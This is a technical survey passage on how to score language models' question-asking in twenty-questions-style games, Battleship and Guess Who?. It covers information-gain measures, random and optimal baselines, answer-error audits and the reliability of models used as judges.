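Questions are hardest to score when there is neither a list of candidates nor a fixed set of replies. *GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025) had models identify everyday objects by asking open questions such as "What material is it made of?" They could ask anything except questions like "What is the object?" Under each set of rules, a model played 858 games, one per object, with up to 50 turns in each. Llama-3.3 70B asked the questions in most experiments. It also answered them and, in a separate role, sorted them into five types: attributes, function, location, category and direct guesses.

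| Questions that Llama-3.3 70B could ask | Objects identified (%) | Average questions in solved games |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 39.4 | 23.3 |
| Yes/no only | 32.1 | 25.0 |
| Attributes only | 35.8 | 23.6 |
| Function only | 31.0 | 24.3 |
| Location only | 18.4 | 24.5 |
| Any, but never the same type twice in a row | 80.0 | 12.6 |
| Open-ended only | 97.4 | 8.3 |
| Open-ended, attributes only | 70.2 | 16.2 |
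| Open-ended, function only | 63.6 | 15.3 |
| Open-ended, location only | 53.5 | 16.6 |

All the restricted versions still allowed direct guesses. Attributes were the most useful single type, probably because an object has a size, shape, colour and material to ask about but only one or two typical uses or places.

When Llama could ask anything, only 5.9% of its questions were open-ended. Requiring open-ended questions raised its success rate from 39.4% to 97.4%. The same requirement raised GPT-4o's rate from 64.1% to 98.5% and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's from 74.1% to 87.3%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025. A free-text reply can carry many bits of information, and a description of what an object is for may come close to naming it, so the higher success rates don't mean that the models became better at dividing up the possibilities.

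The ban on repeating a question type was meant to stop models from asking a series of near-identical questions, such as whether the object was made in Ohio, then New York, then Germany. Such questions fell from 14.4% to 1.3% of Llama's questions, and Llama's success rate doubled. But the ban also raised the share of open-ended questions from 5.9% to 41.8%, so variety alone may not explain the improvement.

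Hutson and colleagues also built two measures of realised information gain. For the concept measure, a Gemini model reads each question and reply, lists up to five concepts, and scores each from −1 to 1 by how strongly the reply supports it. For example, "It's shiny and metallic" might produce metal at 0.9, steel at 0.7 and aluminium at 0.6. The method multiplies each concept's weight by the exponential of its score, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The gain is the KL divergence of the new weights from the previous turn's weights.

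The other measure uses ConceptNet, a public database of common-sense facts. It finds concepts whose wording resembles the reply and keeps only the objects that ConceptNet links to at least one of those concepts. The gain is log₂ of the ratio of the number of objects before the reply to the number after it. This measure relies less on a model's judgement, but it misses facts that ConceptNet lacks and can get the nuances of a reply wrong.

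Games were 43% shorter for each standard deviation of additional gain on the concept measure, and 19% shorter for each on the ConceptNet measure. Average gain per question on the concept measure correlated with game length at −0.63. In 160 games played by two of the researchers and two volunteers, this correlation was −0.95 for the researchers and −0.90 for the volunteers.

These figures warrant caution, partly because averaging realised gain over games of different lengths produces some of the relationship, as in the example with 16 animals. The significance level reported for the −0.63 correlation also corresponds to a sample of roughly 100 games, not 858.

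Hutson and colleagues tuned the concept measure on 40 games, looking for settings that gave it a strong negative correlation with game length. Nine of the 21 combinations they tried gave a positive correlation, which would mean that more informative questions made games longer. The ConceptNet measure has a similar weakness, because only one of the seven thresholds they tested was a statistically significant predictor of shorter games in their survival model.

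The concept measure's units are hard to interpret too. A concept that appears for the first time has a previous probability of almost zero, so it produces a very large divergence. Under the published formula, the reply about a shiny, metallic object would score about 32 bits if all three concepts were new, but identifying one of 858 objects takes only 9.7 bits. The score may therefore largely reflect how many new concepts a reply introduces. That could be a useful sign of progress in an open conversation, but it does not measure how much uncertainty about the Target has fallen. Hutson and colleagues describe their evidence for a general measure of informativeness as preliminary. The success rates in the table do not depend on either measure, so they are the more reliable result.

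### How far to trust a model's judgement

A model-based score is easiest to check when the model only has to answer the question for a given candidate. The model that labelled Huang and colleagues' candidates agreed with a person on 91% of 150 questions about everyday Targets and 93% of 150 about general objects. Errors of this size matter most for bad questions. Suppose the true answer is no for every remaining candidate, but the model wrongly labels 8% of them yes. Without correction, these labels would give the question an EIG of 0.40 bits instead of 0. Huang and colleagues' weights would reduce the score only to about 0.31. Labelling errors can therefore hide redundant questions and make weak Questioners look better than they are.

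Having the model keep track of the belief as well requires trusting it more. Choudhury and colleagues found that GPT-4o regularly proposed candidates that contradicted earlier replies, and did so more often as the conversation got longer. They had the model check its candidates against every past reply, discarded those that failed, and gave the rest equal probability.

Other studies found similar weaknesses. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), larger models followed Bayes' rule more closely, but every model tested changed its beliefs too little. A scorer that updates too little would underestimate the value of a good reply. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that updating got worse over long interactions, which would make scores for late turns less reliable. It also found that in early rounds, models' stated beliefs were further from Bayes'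 rule than the beliefs the researchers read from the models' internal activity.

*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes a test of whether a model's beliefs are consistent that doesn't require a correct answer. The probability a model assigns now should equal the average of the probabilities it would assign after the next piece of evidence, weighted by how likely it rates each outcome. Suppose a model gives the otter a 50% chance and rates yes and no as equally likely replies to a question. If its probability for the otter would rise to 90% after a yes and stay at 50% after a no, the average is 70%, which is higher than its current 50% even though it has not yet received a reply. An EIG calculated from such beliefs would include a gain that does not exist. Experiments from 2024 showed that language models violated this consistency condition on simple statistical problems.

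Newer models update their beliefs much more accurately when they can reason and run code. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, October 2026) compared models' beliefs with the results of Bayes' rule in Twenty Questions and in ProteinWorld, a simulated laboratory whose protein classes and measurements are invented so that models cannot rely on memory. Without reasoning, models generally violated the rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the correct beliefs exactly and remained consistent over more than ten observations. With code, they also closely approximated beliefs that have no exact formula.

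This makes calculation errors a weaker objection to model-based scores than they were in 2025, at least for a scorer with those tools. The inputs to the calculation may still be wrong. ProteinWorld has a definite rule for how probable each measurement is under each class, but a scorer of open-ended questions has to judge for itself how likely a celebrity is to prefer thrash metal. A tester can check those judgements by running the scorer on a closed game where counting gives the exact EIG, and by including some redundant questions, which should score zero.

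## Comparing models with chance, people and optimal play

To interpret a model's score, a tester needs to know how other players do under the same rules. The usual standards are a random player, a greedy player, an optimal player and people. For example, a model might need 8.4 questions on average to identify one of 16 equally likely animals. If the rules let it ask about any group of animals, that is more than twice the four questions the best plan needs. If the rules only allow questions about one animal at a time, no plan averages fewer than 8.4, so the model played perfectly.

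### What each standard shows

A random player chooses among the allowed questions without considering how informative they are, so its results show how much of a score comes from the rules. Suppose the model may ask about four yes/no features, and each of the 16 combinations of features belongs to one animal. Each feature then halves the remaining candidates, regardless of the order in which the player asks. A random player who never repeats a question needs four questions, the same number as the best plan, so a model that also needs four has only shown that it avoids repetition. If the random player may repeat questions, the average rises to 8.3, so a tester should report which version they used.

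When models write their own questions, testers have no list from which to pick at random, but they can use a fixed list of questions as a baseline instead. In Affordance20Q, a baseline that asked the same 20 questions in every game solved slightly more games than GPT-5-mini. Testers can also compare models with a player who asks nothing, as in the medical tests.

Greedy play takes much less computation than optimal play, so a tester can also use it as a standard in larger games. If both need the same number of questions, a model gains nothing by thinking ahead, and the test can't detect planning. Even in the game with cartoon monsters, which Nelson and colleagues constructed to make greedy choice fail, the difference was only an eighth of a question.

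No player can average fewer questions than an optimal one, so the difference between a model's average and the optimal average is the number of questions the model wastes per game. Comparing that number with the waste of random play shows whether it is large. Suppose optimal play averages 4 questions and a model averages 4.5. The model avoids three-quarters of the questions that random play wastes if random play averages 6, but only a sixth if random play averages 4.6.

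Human scores show what players can achieve without exact calculation, although they vary with skill, pay and patience. They are not an upper limit. People beat the entropy rule in Affordance20Q, but in the Battleship study described below, they only matched a program that asked no questions.

### Working out optimal play

To find the best plan, a program starts with the smallest candidate sets and works up to the full one. Let Cost(C) be the average number of further questions that the best plan needs when the candidates in C remain and are equally likely. For yes/no questions with reliable replies:

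Cost(C) = min over q of [1 + (|C_yes| / |C|) × Cost(C_yes) + (|C_no| / |C|) × Cost(C_no)]

Here |C| is the number of candidates in C, and C_yes and C_no are the sets of candidates that remain after a yes or a no to question q. The 1 counts question q, and the other terms average the number of further questions over the two replies. That number is 0 when only one candidate remains or when no allowed question can separate the remaining candidates.

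Suppose the candidates are a bat, an eagle, an otter and a shark, and the player may ask about any group of them:

- **One candidate** costs 0 questions.
- **Two candidates** cost 1, because one question separates them.
- **Three candidates** cost 1 + 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1, or 1.67.
- **Four candidates, split 2/2** by "Can it fly?", cost 1 + 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1, or 2.
- **Four candidates, split 1/3** by "Is it the otter?", cost 1 + 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1.67, or 2.25.

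The best plan therefore starts with "Can it fly?" and takes a quarter of a question less on average. If the rules allowed only questions about single animals, the best plan would average 2.25 questions, and a tester who expected 2 would wrongly blame the model for the difference.

When a test limits the model to a menu of questions, the fair comparison is with the best plan for the same menu. *Optimal sets of questions for Twenty Questions* (2024) notes that the best unrestricted plan for n candidates may use any of 2ⁿ possible questions. A set of roughly 1.25ⁿ questions is enough to play optimally whatever the candidates' probabilities, but for 100 candidates that is still about five billion questions. Far fewer are needed when the candidates are equally likely, though a menu of real attributes may not split even these candidates evenly.

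The calculation is feasible for small menus because different orders of questions lead to the same candidate set. Asking about colour and then shape leaves the same items as asking about shape and then colour, so the program can store the result and reuse it. With eight attributes of up to five values each, every attribute is either unasked or known to have one of those values, so there are at most 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, sets. With 20 yes/no attributes, the limit is about 3.5 billion, although many of those combinations match no item. For larger games, Dutta and colleagues suggest three approximate standards: greedy choice, planning a few questions ahead, or sampling.

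### Optimal Question Asking

Dutta and colleagues built a test called Optimal Question Asking around this recursion. Each game hides one item from a table, and the model asks about one listed attribute per turn. A program looks up the answer and removes the items that don't match. The game ends when one candidate remains or when all the remaining candidates have identical attributes, as some animals in the 100-animal table do.

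| Table | Items | Possible replies | Starting entropy (bits) | Lower bound on average questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places, cars or animals | 25 | Yes or no | 4.64 | 4.6 |
| Places, cars or animals | 100 | Yes or no | 6.64 | 6.6 |
| Abstract objects | 100 | Up to 5 values | 6.64 | 2.9 |
| Abstract objects | 200 | Up to 5 values | 7.64 | 3.3 |
| Abstract objects | 300 | Up to 5 values | 8.23 | 3.5 |

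The last column gives the entropy divided by the most information one reply can carry, which is 1 bit for a yes/no reply and 2.32 bits for a reply with five possible values. The optimal plan can need more questions than this number if the attributes don't split the items evenly.

The researchers tested seven models without tools or code: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4. They used 30 Targets for each table of abstract objects. For each Target, they subtracted the number of questions in the optimal plan from the number the model asked, and called the average difference the planning gap.

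The models reduced the uncertainty steadily but asked more questions than the optimal plan, both in the yes/no tables and in those with more values. This is unsurprising, since no player can average fewer questions than the optimal plan. The number of extra questions matters more, but Dutta and colleagues show the results in graphs of the remaining entropy and do not state each model's planning gap as a number. A reader would also need the results of random play to judge how large the gap is.

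Random play could be hard to beat in the tables of abstract objects. The objects have only eight attributes, so a player who never repeats a question needs at most eight questions. If the values are evenly spread and unrelated to one another, the order of the questions makes little difference, and a random player would come close to the optimal plan.

The gap may also arise because the models had less information than the optimal planner. The prompts that Dutta and colleagues publish list the attributes but not the items' values, while the planner has the whole table and can calculate which attribute splits it most evenly. A model that sees only the names can use general knowledge about animals or cars, but it cannot know whether colour or shape divides 300 invented objects better. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that a test of planning with meaningless names usually has to include the table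 in the prompt. When the table is missing, asking more questions than the optimal planner is only weak evidence that a model plans poorly.

All seven models date from 2025, so the test does not show how close the models of late 2026 come to optimal play.

### Collaborative Battleship

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* compares models with random players, players that calculate their moves, and people in a cooperative two-player version of Battleship. Four ships, each two to five squares long, are hidden on an 8 × 8 board. On each turn, the Questioner either asks a yes/no question or shoots at a square. The Questioner can ask up to 15 questions and take up to 40 shots. The Answerer sees the whole board. The pair wins by sinking every ship.

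There are about a billion possible boards, or roughly 30 bits of uncertainty, and 15 yes/no replies can remove at most 15 bits on average. Players therefore have to learn from their shots as well as their questions, and decide when to shoot and when to ask.

Between November 2024 and January 2025, the researchers recruited 42 people online and put them in pairs. Each pair played six of 18 boards, swapping roles between games, for 126 games in all. People earned 20 cents for each hit and lost 10 cents for each miss. Questions were free.

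Three models played as Questioner: Llama-4-Scout, a small open model from Meta, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5. Each played every board three times, with GPT-5 as the Answerer. The main measure is a targeting score that combines precision, the share of shots that hit, with recall, the share of ship squares found:

targeting score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A player who finds all 14 ship squares in 28 shots has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and a targeting score of 0.67. The researchers also paired games played on the same board. The player who sank all the ships in fewer shots won, and the targeting score broke ties.

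| Questioner | Targeting score | Wins against people (%) | Questions per game | EIG per question (bits) | Questions with zero EIG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shots, no questions | 0.317 | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.367 | 8 | 14.9 | 0.242 | 18.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.450 | 20 | 14.1 | 0.296 | 14.6 |
| Calculated shots, no questions | 0.614 | 46 | 0 | – | – |
| People | 0.615 | 50 | 8.2 | 0.351 | 2.8 |
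| GPT-5 | 0.716 | 74 | 8.0 | 0.470 | 0.2 |

The program in the fourth row shoots at the square most likely to contain a ship, given the hits and misses so far. It matched the human targeting score without asking any questions, so reaching that score does not show that a player asks good ones. The last two columns measure question quality more directly. The researchers assumed that one reply in ten is wrong, which limits the EIG of a question to 0.531 bits. GPT-5 reached 89% of this limit, people 66%, GPT-4o 56% and Llama-4-Scout 46%.

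Much of the difference between the weaker models and people comes from questions with zero EIG, such as Llama-4-Scout's "Is there a ship in row A?" when the answer was already certain. Without such questions, average EIG would be about 0.30 bits for Llama-4-Scout, 0.35 for GPT-4o and 0.36 for people. Most of the difference between GPT-4o and people therefore came from questions whose answers GPT-4o could have worked out.

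The weaker models also tended to ask all their questions at the start of the game. A question asked before the first hit can't reveal which way a partly uncovered ship runs, which may be what the player most needs to know later. People and GPT-5 asked several questions early and saved others for later turns.

People could have played better. On average, they left almost seven free questions unused per game, and pairs who asked more questions tended to have higher targeting scores, with a correlation of 0.68 across the 21 pairs. This correlation does not prove that the extra questions helped, because more careful players may have both asked more and aimed better.

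### Models and people as Answerers

The researchers also tested 15 models as Answerers on 931 questions from the human games. They wrote the correct answers themselves and kept only questions whose answers they all agreed on. The "context" column covers questions that were vague or ambiguous, or that depended on earlier turns, such as "is it in either row c or e?"

| Answerer | Direct reply, all questions (%) | Direct reply, simple (%) | Direct reply, context (%) | With reasoning and code, all questions (%) |
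|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.5 | 92.8 | 91.9 | – |
| o3 | 92.8 | 96.6 | 87.4 | 91.4 |
| o4-mini | 92.7 | 95.3 | 88.9 | 93.0 |
| GPT-5 | 92.4 | 97.0 | 85.9 | 94.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86.8 | 89.3 | 83.3 | 94.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.4 | 86.9 | 78.4 | 93.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.2 | 80.5 | 67.6 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 67.7 | 72.8 | 60.4 | 88.8 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 62.2 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.5 | 52.8 | 52.2 | 82.8 |

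Random guessing would get about 50% right, so GPT-4o-mini's direct replies were hardly better than chance. Having models reason and then write a short program to compute the answer raised accuracy by 14.7 points on average across the 15 models. The strongest models gained little, because they already matched people when replying directly. They did better than people on simple questions but worse when the meaning depended on context.

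Accuracy does not fully capture how helpful human Answerers were. One said that the orange ship was vertical when it was not, and the false reply led their partner to hit the green ship. Some human errors came from unclear wording. When a player asked whether the red ship was close to the green one, the Answerer said no, but the researchers all judged the answer to be yes.

In the model games, GPT-5 answered using reasoning and code, a setup that was 94% accurate on the human questions. The assumed error rate of 10% was therefore probably too high. With a 6% error rate, the EIG limit would be 0.67 bits instead of 0.531. This would raise the scores of all informative questions without changing how questions rank.

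### Three calculated strategies

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* tested which decisions hurt the models' performance most by replacing those decisions one at a time with calculations. All three calculations use the same weighted sample of boards as the EIG estimates.

- **Asking.** The model proposes up to ten questions, and the program picks the one with the highest EIG.
- **Shooting.** The program adds up the weights of the boards that have a ship on each square, and shoots at the square with the highest total.
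- **Deciding.** The program estimates how much the best question would improve the next shot, and asks it only if the improvement is large enough.

For the third strategy, the program finds the best shot after a yes and after a no, then averages their chances of a hit, weighted by how likely each reply is. It multiplies this average by 0.95 and asks the question if the result is higher than the best shot's current chance of a hit. Suppose the best square has a 40% chance of containing a ship, and the two replies are equally likely. If the best square would have a 60% chance after a yes and a 45% chance after a no, the average is 52.5%, which falls to 49.9% after the multiplication. The program asks because this is more than 40%, but it would shoot if the best square already had a 50% chance.

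The factor of 0.95 keeps the program from repeatedly delaying a shot for small improvements. A question can never lower the average chance of a hit, because the program could ignore the reply and shoot at the same square as before. Without the factor, it would prefer to ask whenever a reply might reveal a better square, however small the benefit.

The table shows the targeting score with each strategy. The researchers did not test GPT-5 with all three because of the cost.

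| Calculated decisions | Llama-4-Scout | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.367 | 0.450 | 0.716 |
| Asking | 0.393 | 0.471 | 0.698 |
| Shooting | 0.685 | 0.727 | 0.708 |
| Asking and shooting | 0.741 | 0.753 | 0.722 |
| Asking, shooting and deciding | 0.764 | 0.782 | – |

Calculated asking raised the EIG of Llama-4-Scout's questions from 0.242 to 0.469 bits and that of GPT-4o's from 0.296 to 0.476. It also cut the share of questions with zero EIG to 0.2% and 1.2%, respectively, but raised the targeting scores by only 0.026 and 0.021. Calculated shooting alone, with the models still choosing their own questions, raised those scores by 0.318 and 0.277. The researchers conclude that the weaker models could not turn what they learned into accurate shots.

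Questions still mattered. The program that never asks anything calculates its shots and scores 0.614. With the same shooting method, Llama-4-Scout's own questions raised the score to 0.685 and GPT-4o's raised it to 0.727. Picking the best of ten questions raised the scores further, to 0.741 and 0.753. The same replies helped much less when the model chose its own shots.

GPT-5's score moved by up to 0.018 in either direction under strategies that had no significant effect on it, so gains of 0.02 or 0.03 in the table's other columns are weak evidence of improvement. This applies to calculated asking on its own and to the deciding strategy, which added 0.023 and 0.029.

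Total information does not fully explain the scores either. With calculated asking and shooting, Llama-4-Scout asked 13.9 questions per game, for a total EIG of about 6.7 bits, while GPT-5 asked 7.2, for about 3.6 bits. Their targeting scores were close, at 0.741 and 0.722. A plausible reason is that GPT-5 spread its questions over the game. EIG also counts information about every part of the board equally, whether or not it helps with the next shot.

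With all three strategies, Llama-4-Scout won 83% of comparisons with people and GPT-4o won 82%. Each also won 67% of comparisons with GPT-5 playing alone. Targeting scores improved by a total of 0.397 for Llama-4-Scout and 0.332 for GPT-4o. The range in the paper's abstract, 0.303 to 0.374, matches the gains without the deciding strategy.

The 54 games cost $1.44 with the assisted Llama-4-Scout and about $144 with GPT-5 alone. However, the assisted model relied on a program that the researchers had given the rules for placing ships, while GPT-5 had no such help as a Questioner. The result shows that a weak model can propose good enough questions for a program to choose from, but not that it can search well by itself.

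### Guess Who?

The researchers repeated the experiment with a version of Guess Who? in which a model asks eight questions to identify one of 100 characters and then makes a single guess. GPT-5 again answered the questions. The program used a list of characters instead of sampled boards, and a language model judged which characters fitted each reply. The deciding strategy could not help because the model always asked all eight questions before guessing. The table shows the share of games won in about 60 games per condition.

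| Calculated decisions | Llama-4-Scout (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 61.7 |
| Asking | 45.0 | 72.9 |
| Guessing | 55.0 | 66.7 |
| Asking and guessing | 72.4 | 90.0 |

A random guess succeeds 1% of the time, so both models gained a great deal from their questions even without help. Better questions alone seem to have helped more than in Battleship, perhaps because matching eight replies against a list takes less skill than combining them with a board of hits and misses. The improvement from using both strategies is clear for both models. But with 60 games, the margin of error on each percentage is about 12 points, so GPT-4o's gains from either strategy alone could be chance.

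The models almost never asked questions with zero EIG, even without help. GPT-4o asked none, and Llama-4-Scout asked them 0.6% of the time, compared with 18.5% in Battleship. A low rate of redundant questions in one game is therefore weak evidence of a low rate in another.

Identifying one of 100 equally likely characters takes 6.64 bits of information, so eight yes/no questions would allow a nearly perfect success rate if the replies were reliable and the characters' features allowed fairly even splits. By that standard, GPT-4o's 90% with both strategies was close to the best possible result, and its 61.7% without them was well below it. The researchers did not test people or GPT-5 as Questioners in this game.

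## Finding where a failed search went wrong

GPT-4o lost 38% of its Guess Who? games when it played without help, but that figure doesn't show whether weak questions, wrong replies or wrong conclusions caused the losses. Replacing a model's decisions with calculations, as the Battleship researchers did, can separate these causes, but only if a program can play the game. Another method takes less work because it needs only the record of a finished game.

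### Checking two candidates instead of all of them

In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (September 2026), Peter Potash sorted lost games by checking only two candidates, the Target and the one that the Questioner guessed. A judge, either a person or a model, answers each of the game's questions for both. The tester then takes two steps:

1. **Compare the replies with the judge's answers for the Target.** If any reply is wrong, the cause is an answer error, because that reply eliminated the Target.
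2. **If every reply was correct, compare them with the judge's answers for the guess.** If the guess fits them all, the questions never separated it from the Target, which Potash calls a discrimination failure. If the guess contradicts a reply, the Questioner had enough information to reject it and made a prediction error.

Suppose the candidates are a bat, an eagle, an otter and a shark. The Target is the otter, and the Questioner guesses the shark after two questions.

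| First question | Second question | Result of the check | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it fly? No | Is it a mammal? No | An otter is a mammal | Answer error |
| Can it fly? No | Does it live in water? Yes | Otter and shark both fit | Discrimination failure |
| Can it fly? No | Is it a mammal? Yes | A shark is not a mammal | Prediction error |

With 1,024 candidates and ten questions, the check takes 20 judgements instead of 10,240. Potash needed 2,931 judgements for a whole study of 408 games, at about $2 per judge.

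The check finds only the first fault in a game. A game with a wrong reply in round eight may also have had weak questions in the first seven rounds, but it counts only as an answer error. A correct reply can also mislead. Hutson and colleagues give the example of an object that a person can only just hold. A yes to "Can it be held in your hands?" may steer the Questioner toward something much smaller. Because the smaller object also fits the reply, the check would attribute the failure to the questions.

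A discrimination failure also doesn't prove that any question was poor. In one game that Potash worked through by hand, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 narrowed 16 documents to 9, 5, 3 and then 2, with every reply correct, but guessed the wrong one. Only the first split could have been more even, at 8/8 instead of 9/7. A Questioner who plays this way wins 15 games in 16, so the loss was mostly bad luck. To judge the questions, a tester still has to work out how each one divided all the remaining candidates.

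### Six models and up to 1,024 paragraphs

In Potash's game, the Questioner sees a numbered list of N opening paragraphs from Wikipedia articles, where N ranges from 4 to 1,024. It asks exactly log₂ N yes/no questions (two for 4 paragraphs, ten for 1,024) and then names the paragraph it believes is the Target. The Answerer sees only the Target's title and text and the current question, and replies with one word. The same model plays both roles. On every turn, the Questioner receives the full list and all earlier questions and replies, but it must work out for itself which paragraphs still fit those replies.

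Six models each played 68 games. The table's last column gives the number of games with at least one wrong reply, averaged over all judges except the model itself.

| Model | Wins with 4–32 paragraphs (of 28) | Wins with 64–1,024 paragraphs (of 40) | Win rate (%) | Yes replies to first question (%) | Games with a wrong reply (of 68) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 28 | 28 | 82 | 49 | 7.7 |
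| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28 | 27 | 81 | 41 | 5.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 26 | 25 | 75 | 34 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 25 | 72 | 49 | 13.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 22 | 23 | 66 | 44 | 9.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14 | 14 | 41 | 22 | 32.7 |

All five leading models did clearly better than Opus 5. The order among those five means little, because even the gap between Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 is barely larger than chance would produce. Opus 5 ranked at or near the top of general leaderboards when it came out, and Anthropic sold stronger models, so its last place here is a result on one narrow task.

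Results for a single size are much less certain. Each model played eight games per size (four at the smallest), all with one set of documents. Six wins out of eight are compatible with a true win rate from 41% to 93%. Opus 5 won one game in eight with 16 paragraphs but six in eight with 32, probably because of luck or the particular documents.

### What caused the losses

Opus 5 usually lost because of a wrong reply, while the other models more often failed to separate the Target from another paragraph.

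| | Losses | Answer errors | Discrimination failures | Prediction errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five leading models | 84 | 30 (36%) | 52 (62%) | 2 (2%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40 | 32 (80%) | 7 (18%) | 1 (3%) |

These counts match the verdicts of Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of three models that judged the games. Answer errors account for 47% to 55% of all losses, depending on the judge, but neither group in the table has such an even split between the two kinds of failure.

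Prediction errors were rare, so models almost always named a paragraph that fitted the replies. In five to nine games, depending on the judge, a model won after a wrong reply that should have eliminated the Target. In those games, either the Questioner ignored the reply or the judge was mistaken.

A failed search is not always caused by wrong replies from the Answerer. Questioners failed 72% of the time in the Twenty Questions games that Huang and colleagues ran, but an audit found no wrong reply in 110 of 111 games. The Answerer, GPT-5-mini, agreed with two stronger models on 99.9% of 1,669 replies. The audit covered only questions to which both stronger models gave the same definite answer, so it left out the ambiguous questions where mistakes are most likely. Even so, wrong replies could hardly explain such a high failure rate.

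A tester can also remove answer errors by design. *Game of Thought* reports that wrong replies often forced games to be restarted in its attempt to reproduce an earlier method. Its solution was to store the model's answer to each question for every candidate and use the stored answer as the reply. The reply then always agrees with how the Questioner divides the candidates, even if both are factually wrong.

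### Narrow questions or false noes

A tester can count the share of yes replies without a judge, but this share can mislead as a measure of how informative the questions are. If questions split the candidates evenly, about half the replies should be yes. Opus 5's first questions got a yes only 22% of the time, which makes them seem narrow. But a question that applies to 22% of the paragraphs still yields 0.76 bits, and Potash calculates that ten such questions would leave about five of 1,024 paragraphs.

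But false "no" replies lower the share of "yes" replies, just as narrow questions do. In one game with 16 paragraphs, Opus 5 began with "Is the subject of the document an individual human being?" and GLM-5.3 with "Is the subject of the document an individual person?" Three of the other four models asked nearly the same thing. These questions divide the 16 paragraphs in almost the same way, so Opus 5's opening question was no narrower than theirs.

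The judges' verdicts suggest that the replies were at fault instead. All three judges agreed that 34 of Opus 5's replies were wrong, and 32 of those were false noes. The paragraph's first sentence usually contained the correct answer. Opus 5 replied no when asked whether Daniella Alonso, "an American actress", was a woman. In seven games, it replied no when asked whether a person was an individual human being. Its instructions prohibited defaulting to no when uncertain.

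False noes may not explain the whole deficit. Opus 5 received a yes to 15 of its 68 first questions, or 22%. If all seven false noes about human beings came in the first round, correcting them would raise the share to 32%, and correcting any others from that round would raise it further. Grok 4.6 received a yes to 34% of its first questions and still won 75% of its games. Opus 5's opening questions may therefore have been somewhat narrow, but this is unlikely to be the main reason it lost. Potash describes the opening questions as covering only a fifth of the candidates and later attributes most losses to false noes. The evidence for the later claim is stronger because judges checked the replies themselves.

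One false no also leads to more no replies. Once the Questioner has eliminated the Target, it designs its questions around other paragraphs, and these questions rarely apply to the Target. Opus 5's share of yes replies was 40.5% before the first wrong reply in a game and 15.1% afterwards.

Even when all the replies are correct, an even split between yes and no does not prove that the questions were informative. If half of a model's questions applied to 90% of the candidates and the other half to 10%, half of the replies would be yes, but each question would yield only 0.47 bits. Potash reports a correlation of 0.88 between win rates and the information estimated from the first replies, but the correlation is about zero among the five models other than Opus 5.

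A better test of the Answerer would give it paragraphs and questions outside the game, with yes correct for half the questions and no for the other half, and score the halves separately. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, used this kind of scoring for questions such as whether "probably" implies "might". They took the lower of a model's two accuracies as its score, so a model that always says no gets zero. Only 9 of 29 models beat chance. Most models favoured one answer, some yes and others no.

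Other studies also found a preference for one answer, but none explains Opus 5's false "no" answers. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that five older models leaned towards "no" on English legal texts, usually even when "no" meant agreement. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Haonan Huang, 2026) tested Opus 5 on moral dilemmas. The wording and order of the options affected its answers when it did not reason first, but had little effect at its maximum reasoning setting. These results may not apply to the paragraph game, where Opus 5 replied at a medium setting and the answer was written in the paragraph's first sentence.

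### Faults in prompts, software and judges

The wording of the test's prompt can also produce false "no" replies. In trial games, Potash told the Answerer to reply "on the basis of the document alone". Under that rule, "no" is a correct reply when the Answerer is asked whether a Spanish company is associated with Europe, unless the document mentions that Spain is in Europe. Only 21% of the 24 replies were "yes". The final prompt allowed ordinary world knowledge and used Spain as an example. Opus 5 still replied "no" when asked whether Vocento, "a Spanish mass media group", was Spanish, so the original wording does not explain its errors in the main results.

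The trial games also showed that the Questioner sometimes asked whether the subject was one thing "rather than" another, because a different paragraph had the second property. The Answerer could not see that paragraph and tended to reply no. Potash prohibited such contrasts, and none appeared in a sample of 12 later questions. Opus 5 played all the trial games, so these revisions should, if anything, have helped it more than its rivals.

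A software fault did more damage by turning unfinished replies into moves. At its high reasoning setting, Gemini 3.8 Flash sometimes reached its output limit before finishing a reply. The software should have rejected these replies, but it checked for the cut-off signal only in Anthropic's lower-case spelling, and Google's system sends it in capitals. The software instead searched the unfinished reasoning for anything that resembled a move. It submitted "How many of those are there?" as a question and the stray numbers 30 and 959 as guesses.

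This fault affected 33 of Gemini's 68 games, including all eight with 1,024 paragraphs, which it lost. After Potash corrected the software and lowered the reasoning setting to medium, Gemini won six of the eight. Someone who saw only the original score of zero, and not the individual moves, could have mistaken the fault for an inability to handle long texts.

Models can be lenient when they judge their own games. GPT-5.6 Sol found wrong replies in seven of its own games, while the other two judges found them in 15 and 11. Its counts for the other models were close to the other judges' counts, so it was not lenient towards every model. Gemini found wrong replies in three of its own games, while the other judges each found them in five. Grok 4.6 was no more lenient towards itself than the other judges were towards it. Potash therefore excluded each model's verdicts on itself when comparing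 models. Pairs of judges agreed on 97.8% to 98.7% of individual verdicts, but models can share the same mistakes, and no person checked a sample of the verdicts.

### Questions about the title

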